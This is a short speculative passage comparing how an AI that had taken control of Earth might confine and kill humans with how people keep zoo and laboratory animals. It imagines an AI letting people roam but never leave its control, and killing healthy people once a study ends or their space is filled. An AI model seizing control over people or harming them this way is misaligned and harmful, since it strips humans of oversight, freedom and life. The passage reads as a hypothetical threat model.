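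An AI would probably confine humans differently from the way people confine animals. Owners fence animals in partly because they might not find one that escaped. An AI that controlled the whole Earth could let people travel anywhere on it, because it could always reach them. Humans might then have far more room than any zoo animal but still be unable to leave the AI's control.

The reasons for early death would also change. An AI is unlikely to want people for their meat, so the slaughter of young, healthy farm animals has no obvious human counterpart. The killing of surplus laboratory mice and zoo baboons is a closer match. An AI might kill healthy people because it had finished a study, found a better source of what it wanted, or filled the space it had set aside for them.
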